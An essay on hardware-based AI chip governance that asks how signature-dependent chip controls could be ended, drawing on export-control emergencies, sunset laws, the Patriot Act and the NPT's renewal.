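The off-switch that Petrie designed is harder to retire, because no update could replace the public keys in its circuits. The licensing authority also could not issue a final, unlimited licence, because each security block needs a new signature whenever the chip restarts. Petrie lists the destruction of all the signing keys as an attack, since it would permanently disable the chips. A government would also permanently disable them if it abolished its licensing office and destroyed the keys.

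The office could give up control of the chips by publishing its private keys, which would let owners sign their own licences but would let smugglers and thieves do the same. Petrie recommends different keys for different batches of chips, mainly to limit the damage if a key is stolen, but this would also let the office release old batches one at a time. The office would have to plan from the beginning to publish the keys, because the security modules that usually hold such keys are built not to reveal them.

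Governance that relies on verification-only chips is much easier to end. If governments stop asking for proofs, owners can stop providing them, and the chips will keep working as before.

### An emergency that outlasted its reason

American export controls show how a government can keep a power after the law behind it expires. The Export Administration Act of 1979 was due to lapse in August 2001. On 17 August, President George W. Bush declared its expiry a national emergency and kept the controls in force under a separate emergency law. Earlier presidents had done the same during previous lapses.

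Such an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. In 2018 the stated reason for renewing it was still that Congress had not renewed the act, according to the notice in Visual Compliance's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2018). Congress passed a permanent export control law that same month, but the emergency continued. By 2021 the stated reason was instead that a few sanctions provisions of the 1979 act still depended on emergency powers, according to Visual Compliance's copy of that year's notice. A House of Representatives document of 13 August 2026 records another continuation, 25 years after the original declaration.

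The expiry date had little effect in this case because the government could use another law. Congress never opposed export controls as such, so the case does not show a president keeping a power that everyone else wanted to end. An expiry date in a law on chip rules could fail in the same way. If the law's authority to sign updates expired, a president might continue signing under general emergency powers, and the chips would accept the signatures.

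Other emergencies have lasted even longer. The one that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was renewed again in November 2025, according to the Brennan Center (2026), an American law and policy institute. In 2026, the president also renewed two newer emergencies concerning technology, one from 2019 over communications supply chains (Federal Register notice of 11 May) and one from 2023 over rival countries' progress in sensitive technologies (Federal Register notice of 3 August).

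Some emergencies do end. The Brennan Center (2025) lists one over Panama, from 1988 to 1990, and one over Libya, from 1986 to 2004. The first ended after the United States removed Panama's ruler by force, and the second after Libya gave up its weapons of mass destruction programmes. In both cases, it was easy to recognise when the target had been defeated or had changed its policy. Danger from AI has no such obvious end, so a chip law would need to define what evidence would justify lifting its controls.

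### Britain's temporary terrorism law and other expiry dates

In November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which let the police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge. The Act would expire after six months unless Parliament renewed it. Parliament renewed or re-enacted it for a quarter of a century, then replaced it with a permanent law, the Terrorism Act 2000. Bombings continued into the 1990s, so inertia was not the only reason the powers lasted.

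A later expiry date did work. In 2006 Parliament raised the maximum detention to 28 days, but the longer period would expire unless Parliament renewed it each year. A new government let the longer period lapse in January 2011, and the maximum fell to 14 days, which was still twice the 1974 limit.

The United States had similarly mixed results with the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001. The act set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. The other two lapsed in March 2020, along with a related power from 2004, because the House, the Senate and the president could not agree on a renewal. If these three powers had been permanent, the same disagreement would have left them in force.

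Researchers have studied expiry dates more systematically for government agencies than for emergency powers. The political scientist Richard Kearney reported in 1990 that 36 US states had passed "sunset" laws, under which agencies close unless legislators renew them. About a third of those states had since repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took so much time and closed few important agencies. Texas kept its system, and by its own count has abolished about 40 agencies since 1977 and merged about 50 others. Sunset reviews can remove agencies, but only if legislators keep carrying them out. An agency that controls chips could also cite national security as a reason to renew it, unlike a board that licenses barbers.

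### Satellites on the munitions list

In 1998, after reports that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets, Congress moved commercial communications satellites onto the list of munitions, which put them under the same export rules as missiles. Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman who voted for the change, writes in Townhall that foreign manufacturers then built supply chains without American parts and advertised their satellites as free of American arms rules. The Defense and State Departments eventually concluded that the restrictions were hurting American industry and national security, but they could not relax the restrictions themselves because Congress had written the classification into law.

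Reform took almost 15 years. In January 2013 a new law gave the president back the authority to reclassify satellites, and most commercial ones left the munitions list the following year. Exports to China were still banned.

Tiahrt uses the story to argue against new chip controls, and foreign satellite makers would probably have gained some ground anyway. But his point about the law does not depend on how much business the controls drove away, and it applies directly to the Chip Security Act. The committee version that Rehman quotes makes the basic security mechanism compulsory and the enhanced ones optional. A later administration that found the basic mechanism useless could choose a milder form, but it would need another act of Congress to drop the requirement. It could presumably withdraw an enhanced mechanism on its own.

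### Higgs's ratchet

The American economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that wars and depressions lead governments to take new powers, which shrink afterwards but not to where they would have been without the crisis. Some of the new agencies survive, courts have approved measures they once rejected, and the public has become used to them. Higgs was concerned with the range of decisions that governments made, not only how much they spent.

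The recent chip bills fit the first half of his account. Congress had negotiated over them for months. Momentum then grew in November 2026 amid a scandal about Nvidia's chief executive and questions about the company's relationship with a Singapore firm, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). It would take years to test the second half, about what remains after the alarm fades.

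Critics accept that governments grow in crises but doubt that a ratchet explains the long-term trend. Government also expanded greatly in countries such as Sweden that stayed out of both world wars. The United States ended nearly all its wartime price controls and rationing soon after 1945. The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) that nobody had convincingly explained why emergency restrictions on civil liberties would persist. In their view, American history did not show liberties shrinking from one war to the next.

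Chip rules would supply part of the mechanism these critics found missing. Wartime rationing needed thousands of officials, shops that followed the rules and a public that put up with them, so it tended to collapse once people stopped cooperating. A guarantee processor keeps enforcing its rules as long as the people who sign the updates cooperate. A government could still give up the power, but it would face much less pressure to do so.

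### The order in which the safeguards would arrive

Petrie and colleagues sketch a path that starts with commercial demand, rather than with several states agreeing to share control before anyone builds the hardware. AI companies want to protect their models from theft, and chip makers already sell encryption and attestation for this purpose. Early systems might use a modified network card as the guarantee processor for a whole server, with locks, seals and cameras as physical protection. If sensors detected an intrusion, the system could disable itself by wiping the code it needs to start up.

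Governments could then make the technology a condition of export. Petrie and colleagues were thinking of the AI Diffusion Framework, an American rule of January 2025 that set security conditions for data centres in many countries. International control would come only later, perhaps after a serious AI incident. The major powers would then extend the existing systems to many more data centres, and an international body would review the designs and source code, monitor chip factories and develop a design that all sides could trust.

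On this path, the safeguards against abuse by one government would come last. Shared approval, open designs and international inspection would all have to be added to chips that one company or one state already controlled. Petrie and colleagues regard the system as a temporary solution and acknowledge that it would not be entirely trustworthy at that point, because the chips would have left the factory without international scrutiny.

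The state in control could sign an update that replaced its own key with those of several approvers, but other states would have to trust that it had kept no backdoor. If they didn't, they would have to wait for new chips. If the world's computing power doubled every nine months, older chips would provide only 16 per cent of it two years after every new chip began using an internationally approved design. The plan is therefore plausible if growth continues and the leading state agrees to share control. That state would have less reason to agree once it could control other countries' chips alone.

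Events so far have only loosely followed the first two steps. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Framework and moved to rescind it, which shows that a new control can still be reversed before an industry has been rebuilt around it. But Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence has since gone from an optional service to a requirement for some foreign customers, and Congress has moved towards compulsory tracking. There is no international arrangement for sharing control of either.

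### Would governments impose oversight anyway?

Petrie and colleagues respond to worries about abuse by arguing that states would adopt a comprehensive agreement only if they believed AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Governments that believed this would probably impose some form of oversight anyway, and flexHEG could make that oversight more private, more transparent and less dependent on one state.

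In a panic, a government without precise tools might close data centres or station soldiers in them. An engineer who has spent years on a careful design may be able to offer a better option, which is a good reason to do at least some research on the hardware.

This argument is less convincing as a defence of the adoption path, because on that path the hardware spreads for ordinary reasons before governments believe the danger is that serious. Nvidia's tracking tool and the Chip Security Act, for example, are both aimed at smuggling. By the time governments were afraid enough to want enforcement, the mechanism might already be on most chips, and adding a training limit would seem like a small step.

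The reply also compares the alternatives only at the height of the danger, not afterwards. If governments relied on inspectors and later lost interest, they could send the inspectors home and the data centres would keep running, whereas chips that needed regular signatures would still need them. Inspection also leaves things behind, such as chip registers and agencies with budgets, but none of these can stop a data centre without somebody going there.

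A government that believes oversight is inevitable could still choose verification alone, which Aarne and Petrie themselves consider probably more stable where it is enough. That belief is therefore not a reason to prefer the kind of oversight that is hardest to remove.

### Leaving by making other chips

Petrie and colleagues note that no agreement could bind chip-making states forever, because they could gradually leave by producing chips without the mechanism. This would be slow enough to give the other members time to react.

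Few states could use this exit. Aarne and Petrie write that no single state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, and that members of an agreement might deliberately keep it that way. The Match Act, a bill before Congress, would compel American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. China is still the most likely exception. According to Tiahrt, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators there in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

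How quickly a state could stop relying on controlled chips depends on how fast it can make uncontrolled ones. A state that could double its computing power every nine months would have 60 per cent of that power on uncontrolled chips after a year. If its factories could add only a tenth of its original stock each year, the share would be 23 per cent after three years.

During those years, the state's older chips would still need signatures from the partners it was leaving. If the partners refused, most of the state's computing power would lock within 90 days, so an exit planned as gradual could become a sudden shutdown. The agreement could prevent this by letting a departing state extend the current ruleset on its own chips for, say, three years. Its old chips would keep running under the 10^26 limit while it built replacements. However, this would require each chip to record which state it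 belonged to, which would make it easier to single out a country's chips for other purposes.

Cloud companies and their customers have no comparable exit, because they cannot build chip factories.

### Authority that ends unless someone renews it

Designers could build an end date for the authority into the chips. On that date, a chip would stop requiring signatures and let its owner decide, whereas it would lock at the end of an update's lifetime. Disagreement over renewing the authority would then cause it to lapse, as the surveillance provisions did in 2020, and the chips would keep working.

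The end date creates a new technical problem because the chip's internal clock would have to resist tampering in both directions. An owner might slow the clock to postpone the expiry of an update, or speed it up to reach the end of the authority sooner. An owner could also store chips until the end date and then use them without limits.

Who can renew the authority to change chip rules matters more than how often it must be renewed. American presidents can renew the national emergencies they declare. Congress can vote to end one, but the president can veto the resolution, as President Trump did in 2019 over an emergency at the Mexican border. A better arrangement for chips would give the renewal keys to legislatures or another body that does not write the rules. Each renewal could also require more signatures than the last.

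A high threshold would also create an opportunity for blackmail. If all five approvers had to renew the authority, any one of them could threaten to end the training limit worldwide unless the others met its demands. If only four had to sign, two approvers would have to make the threat together. This threat would put pressure on the states most worried about dangerous AI, whereas a threat to lock chips puts pressure on the states that use them most.

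The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for setting an end date in an international agreement. It took effect in 1970 for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to continue it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The extension was not a failure, since many members valued the treaty, but states without nuclear weapons gave up the chance to demand more disarmament at a later renewal.

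Instead of one date for all chips, each generation could stop needing signatures at a set age, such as six years after manufacture. If the world's computing power doubles every nine months, the chips in use today would by then make up less than half a per cent of it. But the industry had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. At the rate assumed earlier, that many chips could together perform 10^26 operations in about three and a half hours. Many would have worn out and the rest would be scattered among many owners, but a state could collect enough of them for a forbidden run.

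An end date for each generation would not end the authority over newer chips. The law requiring the mechanism in new chips would also have to expire. Legislators would then have to vote again before each generation, when the mechanism is still easy to leave out.

### Who would lose from an exit

The people best placed to remove the power to change chip rules would often have reasons to keep it. Without it, officials in the signing offices would lose their jobs, and a government whose chips dominate the market would lose influence over other countries. States that had fallen behind in AI might lose their only veto over the leading states. Companies that had already paid to comply might not want new competitors to avoid the expense. The public would also lose if the danger the rules were meant to address still existed.

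Those who would gain from removing the power may be harder to organise. A start-up that would train a larger model without the limit may not exist yet, and a customer who pays slightly more for computing power may never learn why.

But chip controls also burden some very large companies, which can fight back. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that Nvidia led a lobbying effort in 2025, with White House support, that removed the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American companies first claim on AI chips before manufacturers could sell them to China. Nvidia only had to stop Congress from acting, whereas to remove a chip mechanism already required by law, it would have to persuade Congress to act. By then, its newest products would have the mechanism built in.
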